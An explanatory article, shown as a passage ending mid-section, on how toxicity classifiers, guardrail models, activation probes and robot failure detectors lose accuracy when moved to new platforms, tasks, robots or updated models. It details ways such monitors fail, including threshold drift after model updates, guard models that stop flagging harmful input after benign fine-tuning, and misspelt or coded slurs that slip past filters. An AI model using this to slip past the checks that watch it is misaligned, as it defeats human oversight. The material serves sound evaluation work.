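# How safety and moderation classifiers perform when moved to new products or robots

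## What these classifiers do and why they are reused

A safety or moderation classifier labels messages, language model outputs or robot actions as acceptable or unacceptable. Publishers use these classifiers to hold back abusive comments, companies use them to screen chatbot conversations, and robotics researchers use them to stop a robot arm before it breaks something. Developers tend to train a classifier in one setting and reuse it on a different site, under different rules or on a different robot. The error rates they measured in the first setting often do not hold in the new one.

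### One message and one robot action

Suppose a member of an online forum types "I f*****g love you man". The forum runs on Discourse, a discussion package with a plugin for Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The plugin sends the text to Jigsaw's model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model takes the text as raw bytes and learns to group neighbouring bytes into blocks of one to four, which helps it cope with misspellings and emojis that a fixed vocabulary would miss. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, turns the blocks into an internal representation, a long list of numbers that encodes what the network has extracted from the text. A final layer reduces that list to a score between 0 and 1.

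The forum's owner sets the threshold, the score above which the software acts. Discourse suggests about 0.85 for a pop-up that asks the writer to reconsider, and 0.9 for a flag to the moderators. In an example from its documentation, the standard model flags this same affectionate sentence, but a second model, which Jigsaw trained to recognise only very toxic comments, lets it through. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, an older guide to a commenting system for news sites, gives a default threshold of 0.8. A comment that stayed above it after a warning went to a moderator's queue. A comment that scored 0.83 would therefore appear at once on the Discourse forum but wait for a moderator under Coral's rule.

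A robot's action passes through the same stages. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector, a classifier that predicts during a task whether the robot is failing. The robot's control policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the next few movements. As the VLA model computes each batch of movements, the detector copies the numbers from the model's last internal layer and feeds them to a small network of one or two layers, which returns a failure score. While the robot's arm carries a pot normally, for example, those numbers resemble the ones from other successful attempts. If the arm drops the pot, they shift into a region where failed attempts at quite different tasks also lie, and the score rises. Once the score passes a threshold, the system aborts the task or a person takes over. Conformal prediction sets the threshold, using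 held-out attempts to bound the rate of false alarms.

### Four kinds of classifier

Perspective API is a toxicity classifier. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make someone leave the discussion. The service gives separate scores for insults, threats and attacks on identity.

A guardrail model checks another model's inputs or outputs. The gaming platform Roblox built one on a Llama language model with 8 billion parameters. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists the 25 kinds of violation in the company's rulebook, from terrorism to asking for donations. If a chatbot on the platform invited a child to continue the conversation in another app, the guardrail should mark the reply as directing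 users off the platform.

Many guardrails are large language models that write out their verdicts in words, some after a passage of reasoning. However, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small single-pass classifier performed about as well as a much larger reasoning model on current benchmarks. The method in *PGuard* (2026) is more like the robot failure detector. It uses the internal states of the model it monitors to compute a risk score for each category at every position in the text.

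Where a failure detector follows a whole attempt at a task, a safety filter works action by action. It judges each movement that the control policy proposes and replaces those it scores as unsafe. Picture a two-armed robot that reaches past a box. The gripper has a clear path but the elbow would hit the box, so the filter substitutes a movement that keeps the elbow away. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, build the score from a function h(s), which is negative whenever the robot's state s counts as a failure, such as a collision. The value of a state is

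V(s) = the maximum, over all control policies, of the minimum of h over all future times.

V(s) is the smallest safety margin the robot will meet if it acts as well as it can from now on. A negative value means the robot can no longer prevent the failure. Nobody can compute this function exactly for a system with many joints and cameras, so researchers train a network to approximate it. Like any other classifier, this network can make errors in new surroundings.

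### Counting the errors

The counts below are invented, for a classifier that screens 10,000 messages of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 80 of 200, or 40%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 120 of 9,900, or about 1.2%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80) = 0.53, and it stays low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes. The harmless class has an F1 of 0.99 here, so macro-F1 is 0.76, which makes the same classifier look much better. For a robot, the "harmful" row holds failing attempts or unsafe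 actions, and a false positive is a needless stop.

Accuracy is a nearly useless measure of these classifiers. It is 98.6% in the table, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. In real traffic, harmful content can be much rarer than the 1% in the table. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, which describes OpenAI's moderation classifier, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%.

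All of these figures depend on where the owner sets the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. AUROC can therefore stay high even when the threshold has stopped working. If every score dropped by 0.2 after a move, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a forum that flags messages scoring above 0.9 would no longer flag any.

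### Source, target and shift

The source setting is where developers trained the classifier, and the target setting is where someone uses it. Distribution shift is any difference between the two in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them. It has three basic forms, and moving a classifier in practice usually involves more than one.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not. Markov and colleagues encountered it when they tried public datasets, which consist mostly of short texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter. OpenAI's own traffic had much longer texts, which often included worked examples for the language model. A threat has the same correct label in both, but a classifier trained on tweets has had few examples of threats in the middle of a long prompt.

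Label shift means that the share of harmful or failing cases changes while each class looks the same as before. Suppose the forum in the table received only 10 harmful messages in 10,000. The classifier would still catch 80% of them and flag 1.2% of the harmless ones, but its precision would fall from 40% to about 6%. Robot failure rates can also change a lot. *SAFE* cites success rates of 80–90% for VLA models on tasks they were trained on and 30–60% on new ones, so failures become several times as common. The new tasks also involve new scenes and objects, so this is a mixture of label shift and covariate shift.

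Concept shift occurs when the same input needs a different label in the target setting. Nandwana and colleagues give the example of dating content, which may be fine in a product for adults but is out of place in one for under-18s. For robots, Tabbara and colleagues note that the same gripper movement can be safe for one machine and unsafe for another, because the links and joints behind the gripper move differently. More data from the source setting cannot fix this, because the old labels are wrong in the target setting. Giving the classifier the missing information can help. If a filter also receives a description of the robot's body, or a guardrail receives the product's rules along with the message, the input itself differs between settings. The problem then becomes covariate shift, and the classifier can, at least in principle, generalise to the new input.

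Domain adaptation means using data from the target setting to adjust a classifier so that it works there. It is most useful when labelled examples are plentiful in the source setting and scarce in the target.

### Why developers reuse classifiers

Labelling data takes a lot of human work. Lees and colleagues describe a training set for Perspective API with 38 million records labelled by human annotators. For Roblox's smaller evaluation set of 2,872 examples, three experts labelled every response, and a label counted only if two of them agreed. Rare harms require even more work because examples are hard to find. At the rate of self-harm in OpenAI's sample, a team that drew prompts at random would have to read about 250,000 of them to find 100 cases.

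Language models can now produce labels far faster than people. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026) summarises a survey in which Google researchers describe human annotation as slow, expensive and inconsistent, especially for abuse that depends on context. But the survey also found that models tuned to follow instructions tend to miss abuse, while models tuned on human feedback tend to label too much content as abusive, so people still have to check a sample of the labels by hand.

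Collecting training data for robots is dangerous as well as expensive. A detector like the one in *SAFE* learns from both failed and successful attempts, so somebody has to let the robot fail repeatedly and record the outcome of each attempt. On a real arm, even a small error can create a hazard. *CrossSafe* adds that building a separate dataset for every robot platform is expensive and limits how useful one robot's data can be for another. Its own experiments take place in a simulator, where collisions do no damage, but moving from there to a real robot is also a transfer, with the simulator as the source and the robot as the target.

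### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API is a very large case of reuse, but it is about to shut down. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports more than 1,000 partners since 2017 and almost two billion uses a day, in 18 languages. The API helped the New York Times triple the number of articles open to comments. Jigsaw will keep the service running until 31 December 2026 but will not offer direct migration support, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped taking new requests for access after February. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

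Sites that still depend on the service therefore have to move to a classifier built elsewhere, with different training data and definitions of harm. In Discourse's support thread, forum owners are advised to switch to a general language model through the company's AI plugin, which they can adapt to their own community. The old thresholds of 0.85 and 0.9 may not carry over, because they were set on Perspective's scale.

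Researchers also rely on a classifier they do not control. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 treated it as a baseline to test, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discourse, 29 used it to filter training data and 18 critiqued it. Most of this work used the classifier as a measuring instrument.

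Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without version numbers or a changelog. Hartmann and colleagues report that when an earlier team rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used set of test prompts, with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark also changed. These results shifted even though the researchers had not moved the model to a new setting. The scores were also hard to interpret from the start, because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike a real forum. Researchers chose thresholds separately for each study and often did not report them.

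Hartmann and colleagues are critical of the alternatives to Perspective. Detoxify, the most popular open one, was trained on Jigsaw's own competition data and covers seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and its model may change while the model name stays the same. Open guardrail models such as Llama Guard accept a written definition of harm in the prompt, so whoever writes the prompt has to define harm. They find no classifier that has both a fixed, citable version and a description of what it measures and where that stops applying. However, theirs is a position paper, and they did not test the alternatives. They also concede that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. Their survey is good evidence of dependence on Perspective but weaker evidence of how well the alternatives would perform.

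### What can change in a move

A site that leaves Perspective for a guardrail model changes several things at once. Across text and robots, these are the main ones:

- The users. Members of a gaming forum may swear at each other in friendship, while readers of a newspaper mostly do so in anger.
- The content policy, meaning the written rules that say what a product allows. Roblox forbids players to solicit donations, and a fundraising site could hardly do the same.
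- The input format. The baselines in *UniGuard* (2026) include guardrails for single prompts and responses and others for the records of AI agents, which contain tool calls and many intermediate steps.
- The watched model. Some guardrails and failure detectors take their input from inside another model, and if a developer replaces that model, the same numbers may no longer mean the same thing.
- The task. A detector that learned from a robot moving pots may have to judge the same robot closing a drawer.
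- The body, or embodiment: the robot's links, joints, sensors and actuators, and their limits. Tabbara and colleagues vary it directly, training their filter on four two-armed robots and testing it on a fifth.

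## How a move reduces accuracy

These changes reduce accuracy through five mechanisms: unfamiliar inputs, a different share of harmful cases, a threshold that no longer fits, a different meaning of the label, and a change in the internal representation that the classifier uses. A team that takes over a classifier usually has plenty of data from the target setting but few labels for it, and the team can detect only some of these mechanisms from unlabelled data.

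### Unfamiliar inputs and shortcut features

A text classifier learns which features of its training messages are associated with harm. Messages in the target setting may lack those features or contain new ones. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) describes how writers misspell slurs to get past filters, or use ordinary words such as "Skype" and "banana" as code for them. A fixed vocabulary may lack the misspelt slur, and it contains the code word only with its everyday meaning. The review cites a comparison of several models in which 30% of the harmful Wikipedia comments that the models missed, and 43% of the harmful tweets they missed, contained rare or unknown words. These figures suggest that such words caused some of the errors but do not prove it, because the harmful messages that the models caught may have contained them too.

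A shortcut feature predicts the label in the source data but does not itself make a message harmful. If most harmful prompts in a training set contain words like "kill" and most harmless ones do not, a classifier can do well on the source test set by responding to those words alone. It will flag a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process, and it may miss a dangerous request that is worded politely.

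Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on one safety benchmark and tested them on another. Probes are small linear classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The training benchmark, XSTest, has 450 prompts, and its safe and unsafe halves deliberately share the same alarming words. On held-out XSTest prompts, the probes had an AUROC of 88–93%, compared with 73% for a classifier given only the characters of the text, so the probes were clearly using more than vocabulary. On OR-Bench, a benchmark made by other people, the probes' AUROC dropped to 67–84% and the text classifier's to 64%. For one of the four models, the probe was barely better than the text classifier on OR-Bench.

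At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. This suggests the probes had partly learned to detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. Some of the "harmless" labels, which come from OR-Bench's own moderation process, may be wrong, but mislabelling would have to be very common to explain why about a third of the prompts were flagged. Tsatsos also cites a more negative result by Wang and colleagues, who found that probes for malicious inputs relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Simple classifiers based on word counts performed as well as those probes, and both failed on new data.

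Unlabelled data can show that the inputs have changed. If a team can train a second classifier to tell source messages from target messages, the two sets differ. The difference may not affect accuracy, though. For example, the target messages may be longer, but a toxicity classifier may handle long and short messages equally well. Shortcuts, such as treating the word "kill" as a sign of toxicity, are harder to find this way. The word may be equally common on a news site and in a programming forum, so the unlabelled text doesn't look unusual. A sudden rise in flags is a clue, but someone still has to read the flagged messages to find out whether they are harmful.

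### A changed share of harmful cases

Label shift lowers precision when harm becomes rarer. To see by how much, write π for the share of messages that are harmful. Then

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)).

Take a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and give it 10,000 messages in each of two settings.

| | 20% harmful | 1% harmful |
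|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 2,000 | 100 |
| Harmful and flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Harmless messages | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Harmless and flagged | 400 | 495 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.15 |

In the first setting, fewer than one flag in five is wrong. In the second, a moderator has to dismiss more than five harmless messages for each harmful one they find. F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.26, while recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC stay the same. To restore a precision of 0.82 at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.2%. This is one reason precision and F1 from a test set with many harmful examples are a poor guide to performance on real traffic.

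Moving a robot to new tasks can make failures more common. If a failure detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, its precision then rises, but it also misses more failures in total. For example, if a robot fails at 15% of familiar tasks and 55% of new ones, a detector with a recall of 0.90 misses failures in 1.5% of all attempts at familiar tasks and 5.5% of all attempts at new ones.

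Unlabelled data can reveal this mechanism, provided that nothing else has changed. The classifier in the table flags 22% of messages in the first setting and 5.85% in the second. Anyone who knows its recall and false-positive rate can work backwards:

π = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

If the classifier flags 5.85% of messages, the formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.01, which is the true harmful share. Methods that correct a classifier for changed prevalence start from estimates like this. When harm is rare, though, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If the rate in the new setting were 6% instead of 5%, the classifier would flag 6.84% of messages, and the formula would put the harmful share at 2.2%, more than double the true share.

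### A threshold that no longer fits

A classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay the same only if its scores stay where they were relative to the threshold. Tsatsos set a threshold at which each probe caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. With the same models and threshold, the probes caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts received lower scores.

The scores can also change when the prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, examined 16 public updates of language models. They trained probes on each model before its update, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probes and thresholds to the updated model. In the worst case, an update from base Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01%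 to 15.12%, while the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

Such a threshold lies far out in the tail of the harmless scores, so a moderate shift in the scores can greatly change the false-positive rate. If the harmless scores follow a bell curve, the 1% threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If every score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. AUROC does not change, because the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount. In the experiments, the spread of the scores changed as well as their mean. Shire and Kim found that the two changes together accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 comparisons from their second round of tests. The shift in the mean alone did so in 73%.

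After the Mistral update, the probe caught 79% of harmful prompts, up from 40%. A later update, from version 0.1 of the instruction-tuned model to version 0.2, lowered the probe's scores instead. The false-positive rate dropped to roughly a twentieth of its old value, and detection of harmful prompts fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC was again almost unchanged, at 97–98%.

In the first round of tests, mostly on base models that developers had turned into chat models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 cases. In the second round, on later updates and training steps, it doubled in 2 of 9 cases and fell by more than half in one. The two rounds also used different prompt formats, and Shire and Kim point out that their design cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the type of model change. The results therefore don't show that updates between chat models are safer.

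Whether an operator notices a loss of accuracy depends on what data they have kept. They can run a stored set of known harmless prompts through the new model and count the flags, which takes no new labels. This measures the false-positive rate, but measuring recall requires known harmful prompts. Live traffic is harder to interpret, because a fall in the share of flagged messages could mean that users have become better behaved or that all the scores have dropped.

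### A changed meaning of the label

Datasets define harmful content differently, even when they use the same label. In the datasets that Yin and Zubiaga compare, the labels for the harmful class include "hateful", "attacking", "toxic", "misogynous" and "flame". An insult aimed at one person but unrelated to their identity is a positive example in a dataset of personal attacks and a negative one in a dataset of hate speech. Yin and Zubiaga also cite a study that averaged the word vectors of each class and found that "hate speech" in one widely used Twitter dataset was very different from "hate speech" in another, and closer to "identity hate" in a collection of Wikipedia comments.

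A guardrail model's list of hazards can change between versions, along with the model itself. Shire and Kim left successive releases of Llama Guard out of their main comparison because the developers had changed both, which would have made it hard to tell whether a new verdict was an error or the result of a new rule.

Labelled data is needed to detect that a new product has a different standard for removing messages. Two forums may receive exactly the same messages, with the same lengths, vocabulary and classifier scores, and still disagree about which ones to remove.

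### The Ben-David bound

A theorem from 2010 makes this limit precise. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for a classifier h from a family H, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ.

The source error is the share of source items that h labels wrongly. A developer can measure it on an ordinary labelled test set.

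The second term, ½ d, measures how much the source and target inputs differ. Any two classifiers in the family disagree with each other at some rate on source data and at some rate on target data, and ½ d is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. It is 0 if every pair disagrees equally often on both, and it can be as large as 1. Disagreement between two classifiers does not depend on the correct answer, so researchers can estimate d from unlabelled data. In practice they approximate it by training a classifier to tell source from target, as described above, and converting its error into a distance. If that classifier does no better than chance, the estimated distance is zero. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow.

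The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve. The classifier that achieves this minimum is h*.

The proof is short and shows where each term comes from:

1. When h is wrong on a target item, either h* is wrong on it too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target data.
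2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on source data plus ½ d.
3. When h and h* disagree on a source item, at least one of them is wrong. So their disagreement there is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, then ½ d, then the two errors of h*, which make up λ.

Suppose two forums receive identical streams of messages, so d is zero. Friendly insults make up 10% of the messages, and one forum allows them while the other removes them. Any classifier must give each insult a single label, which is wrong in one of the forums. Its error rates in the two forums therefore add up to at least 10%, so λ is at least 10%. A classifier that makes no mistakes in the first forum is wrong about exactly 10% of messages in the second. Collecting more unlabelled messages from the second forum would not help,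 because they are identical to those from the first.

The outlook is much better when both settings use the same labelling rules. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if the settings share one labelling rule and the classifier family can express it. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of adapting a spam filter for a new user. People receive different email but mostly agree about what spam is. Checking for such agreement is difficult because estimating λ usually takes at least some labelled data from the target setting, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out.

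Methods that make source and target look alike inside the network reduce d, but they may also raise λ, which depends on the features too. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a case in which features from domain-adversarial training, a method that aligns the two domains, had a much higher λ than the features of an ordinary pre-trained image network. This can happen when the training matches harmful items from one setting with harmless items from the other, because no classifier using those features can then separate harmful from harmless items in both settings.

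The bound is useful for reasoning about a move but rarely for predicting the error after it. If a classifier can tell source data from target data with 10% error, the estimate of ½ d is 0.8, and the bound allows almost any target error. The bound also counts all errors equally. If 1% of messages are harmful, a moderation classifier can miss all of them and still have a target error of only 1%.

### A changed internal representation

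When a developer updates the model that a probe monitors, the same message produces different activations, but the probe still applies its old weights. A failure detector has the same problem when someone replaces the robot's control policy.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) claim in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that even tiny changes of this sort are catastrophic. They took 10,000 news-site comments, half of them toxic, from the Civil Comments dataset. For each comment they extracted an embedding, a list of 896 or 1,024 numbers from the last token position of a Qwen language model, and scaled it to length 1. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings, froze it, and simulated model updates by applying artificial noise of increasing size σ to the test embeddings.

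According to the paper's abstract, noise with σ = 0.02, which corresponds to a rotation of about one degree, reduced AUROC from 85% to 50%. The paper's nearest detailed result is for σ = 0.028, where AUROC was 49.75%. The classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator monitoring average confidence would have seen little sign of the drop in AUROC.

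The one-degree figure is geometrically implausible. Rotating a vector of length 1 by one degree moves its tip by about 0.017. The boundary of a linear classifier is flat, so only comments whose embeddings lie within 0.017 of it can change sides. For accuracy to fall to chance, most of the comments would have to lie that close to the boundary. This could happen if the embeddings were packed very tightly together, but the paper doesn't report how many comments are near the boundary.

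The equations in its appendix suggest a simpler explanation. For the Gaussian noise, σ is the size of the disturbance to each coordinate, not to the whole embedding. The paper's signal-to-noise calculation is consistent with this, since it multiplies σ² by 896, the number of coordinates. A typical coordinate of such an embedding is only about 0.033, so noise of 0.02 is more than half its size. Across all 896 coordinates, the noise has a length of about σ × √896, which is 0.6 for σ = 0.02. Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so it rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees.

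| σ per coordinate | Length of the whole disturbance | Approximate rotation | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 17° | AUROC falls by less than 5% below this level |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 31° | Near guessing above this level |
| 0.028 | 0.84 | 40° | AUROC 49.75% |
| 0.15 | 4.5 | 77° | AUROC about 50% |

If the experiments followed the published equations, the classifier in the Gaussian case tolerated random rotations of up to about 17 degrees and failed somewhere between 17 and 40 degrees. This is much less alarming than the abstract suggests.

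Sahoo and colleagues also tested a directional disturbance, for which σ is the size of the whole change, and report the same collapse at the largest σ. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, which adds one fixed vector to every embedding. That would shift all of a linear classifier's scores by the same amount, apart from a small effect of rescaling the embeddings to length 1, so AUROC should hardly change. The code may differ from the equation. Until someone reruns the directional test, it is weak support for the one-degree claim.

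Artificial noise is also a doubtful substitute for a model update. It shifts each comment's representation in a random direction, so the representations of two nearly identical comments move apart. A real update would probably shift both in a similar way, because both comments pass through the same new network. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not reflect how real updates behave, and they list the size of drift in production as unknown.

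Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two real successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. In the reasoning models, the activations for individual prompts also rotated by roughly 16 to 38 degrees (cosines of 0.79 to 0.96). Sahoo and colleagues' classifier collapsed at about these angles, yet the AUROC of Tsatsos's probes on XSTest changed by between −1.1 and +2.7 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different layers and averaged over different tokens, but it shows that the size of a rotation does not determine how much a classifier's performance drops.

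A probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, and a real update can rotate them mostly in other directions. Based on simple geometry, rotation should have left the probes with 82–86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts that was available in the reasoning models, but they kept 88–98%. Tsatsos treats this result as exploratory, and it covers only four model families and one recipe for making the reasoning models.

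Tsatsos's results also count against another claim by Sahoo and colleagues, that instruction tuning makes toxic and safe text harder to separate. Sahoo and colleagues compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruction-tuned one of 4 billion, so the difference could come from size. Tsatsos compared models of the same size and found that toxic and safe text were slightly easier to separate in the successor in all eight cases.

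Still, some real updates reduce accuracy substantially. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost roughly 8–10 points of AUROC after the model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests using LoRA or QLoRA, two common lightweight methods. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, had no comparable effect. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found the same contrast, and reports that the information about harm usually remains in the model after fine-tuning, but the old probe's direction no longer matches it.

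The content of the fine-tuning appears to matter more than its length. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and, separately, on safety data, for 100 steps each. At the worst layer, the monitoring classifier's false-positive rate was 1.4 times its target after the general instructions and 10.5 times after the safety data. An update meant to make a model safer can therefore be especially bad for a classifier that monitors it.

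Fine-tuning a guardrail model itself can reduce accuracy even more. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* describes three guard models that lost the internal boundary between harmful and harmless content after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data. One of them, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of harmful inputs to refusing none, and all its outputs became ambiguous. Unlike the probe experiments, these results involve changes to the classifier's own weights and don't rely on simulated noise.

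An operator can detect a changed representation without labels by running the same messages through the old and new models and comparing the activations. However, the size of the change doesn't reliably indicate whether the classifier still works. In Tsatsos's tests, large rotations of the representation did little harm. Shire and Kim found that a probe's false-positive rate roughly tripled after an update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, even though a standard measure of similarity between the two models never fell below 0.993 out of 1 at any layer.

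## Text moderation moved between platforms and communities

Researchers use cross-dataset tests to measure how much performance a text classifier loses when it is moved. They train the classifier on labelled posts from one dataset, then score it on held-out posts from that dataset and on a second dataset that other people collected and labelled, often from another platform. The drop is the first score minus the second, usually in macro-F1 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

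Testing hate-speech classifiers on datasets they weren't trained on became common around 2018, and Yin and Zubiaga compare the early results. Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) moved several models between Twitter hate-speech datasets, including an LSTM, a neural network that processes text one word at a time. Macro-F1 fell by more than 30 points. Swamy and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of test on BERT, a transformer that had already learned general English from a large body of text. Its score fell by 2 to 30 points across pairs of four datasets. Arango and colleagues (2020) found drops of around 30 points for two older models that had been considered the best available. BERT did slightly better than earlier models, but its results varied so much that the choice of datasets clearly mattered a great deal.

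### What a drop contains

Part of the drop can come from an inflated score on the original platform. Arango and colleagues found a mistake in the development of each of the two models they tested. In one case, the developers had extracted features from the training and test posts together. In the other, they had duplicated posts from the rarer class before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could appear in both the training and test sets. Correcting such mistakes shrinks the drop by lowering the original score, without improving the classifier's performance on the new platform.

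Author overlap has a similar effect. If a few prolific users wrote most of the hateful posts in a dataset, a random split puts each user's posts on both sides, and a classifier can do well by recognising their favourite topics and phrases. *LLMs and Finetuning* (Nasir, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) cites Arango and colleagues for the claim that the number of authors affects cross-dataset results. Keeping all of a user's posts on one side of the split would remove this advantage and give a more realistic score on the original dataset.

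Keyword sampling can make the drop in performance between datasets look larger or smaller than it is. Hateful posts are rare, so researchers often search for particular slurs or hashtags and label the results. The search terms then appear in both the training and the test posts, where a classifier can use them as shortcuts. This raises its score on the original dataset and makes the drop to a differently collected dataset look larger. If two teams used similar search terms, the shortcut works on both datasets and the drop looks smaller. Swamy and colleagues found that BERT transferred well between two such Twitter datasets, but a site that applied the same classifier to all its posts could see a much larger drop.

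The share of explicit abuse in a dataset also affects how well classifiers transfer. Wiegand and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on any one of three datasets scored above 70 F1 on the other two, while pairs involving any other dataset scored around 60 or less. They attributed the higher scores to a larger share of explicit abuse and less biased sampling in the three datasets. Slurs vary little between platforms, so a test between two explicit datasets shows a smaller drop than a test on sarcasm or coded language would. Researchers disagree about which training data transfer best. Swamy and colleagues favoured datasets with a large share of abusive posts, but two of the best sources in Wiegand and colleagues' comparison had the smallest shares of such posts.

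A classifier's score can drop when the definition of harm changes, even if it makes no mistakes under the original definition. *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* (Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments on political news, each judged by five crowdworkers as hateful, offensive, toxic or none of these. In a subset of 823 comments, a majority called 216 both offensive and toxic, 72 offensive but not toxic, and 65 toxic but not offensive. A classifier that reproduced the "toxic" labels perfectly would therefore score an F1 of 76 as a detector of offensive comments and 53 as a detector of hateful ones. Some of these differences are noise, because the crowdworkers often disagreed, but the platform, period and crowdworkers were the same for all three labels.

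The full drop matters to a moderator who has to enforce the target platform's rules. But when the datasets use different definitions, the drop overstates how much trouble the classifier has with new language.

### Newer language models

Nasir and colleagues appear to show that larger language models have solved the problem of moving classifiers between datasets. They trained a small classifier on embeddings from LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, two open models with seven billion parameters each, using 2,000 posts from one of nine datasets, and tested it on the other eight. The best F1 for each target dataset was between 95.2 and 100.

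These scores are too high to be credible, given how often human annotators disagree on this subject. Overlap between training and test posts can explain at most part of the problem. Some of the language models had already been fine-tuned on 1,000 posts from each of the nine datasets, including the targets, and were tested on whole datasets, which included those posts. But on posts from the social network Gab, a version without that fine-tuning still had a home score of 99.4, compared with 89.6 for the best earlier model, and at most 2,000 of the 32,010 test posts had been in its training set.

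Nasir and colleagues suspect that three of the Twitter datasets were in the language models' original training data. They also converted each post to a format with instruction, input and output fields, and their description does not rule out that the output field gave the classifier the correct label. They report that reviewers found the results too good to be true, and that software changes prevented them from reproducing the results within three months. The study is therefore poor evidence that the loss has disappeared.

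In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on explicit hate speech and test it on implicit hate speech, or the reverse. Their method, CADET, divides the representation of a post into the writer's motivation, the target group, the style and the surrounding context, such as the platform. The hate classifier uses only the motivation part, and training penalises it if its prediction changes when the style is switched. They report an average macro-F1 of 81, a relative improvement of 13% over the best earlier method, which implies about 72 for that method. Style is only one of the things that change between platforms, so the result does not show how much CADET's performance would drop if it were moved from one platform to another.

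### Fifteen Reddit communities

Reddit allows a cleaner comparison because its communities share one site and one kind of message but have different rules and moderators. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 comments from each of 15 communities, posted in 2016 and 2017. Moderators had removed half of the comments in each set. For each community, they fine-tuned three small language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral NeMo) on 8,000 comments and tested them on the other 2,000. The models received each comment with the one before it and the community's rules.

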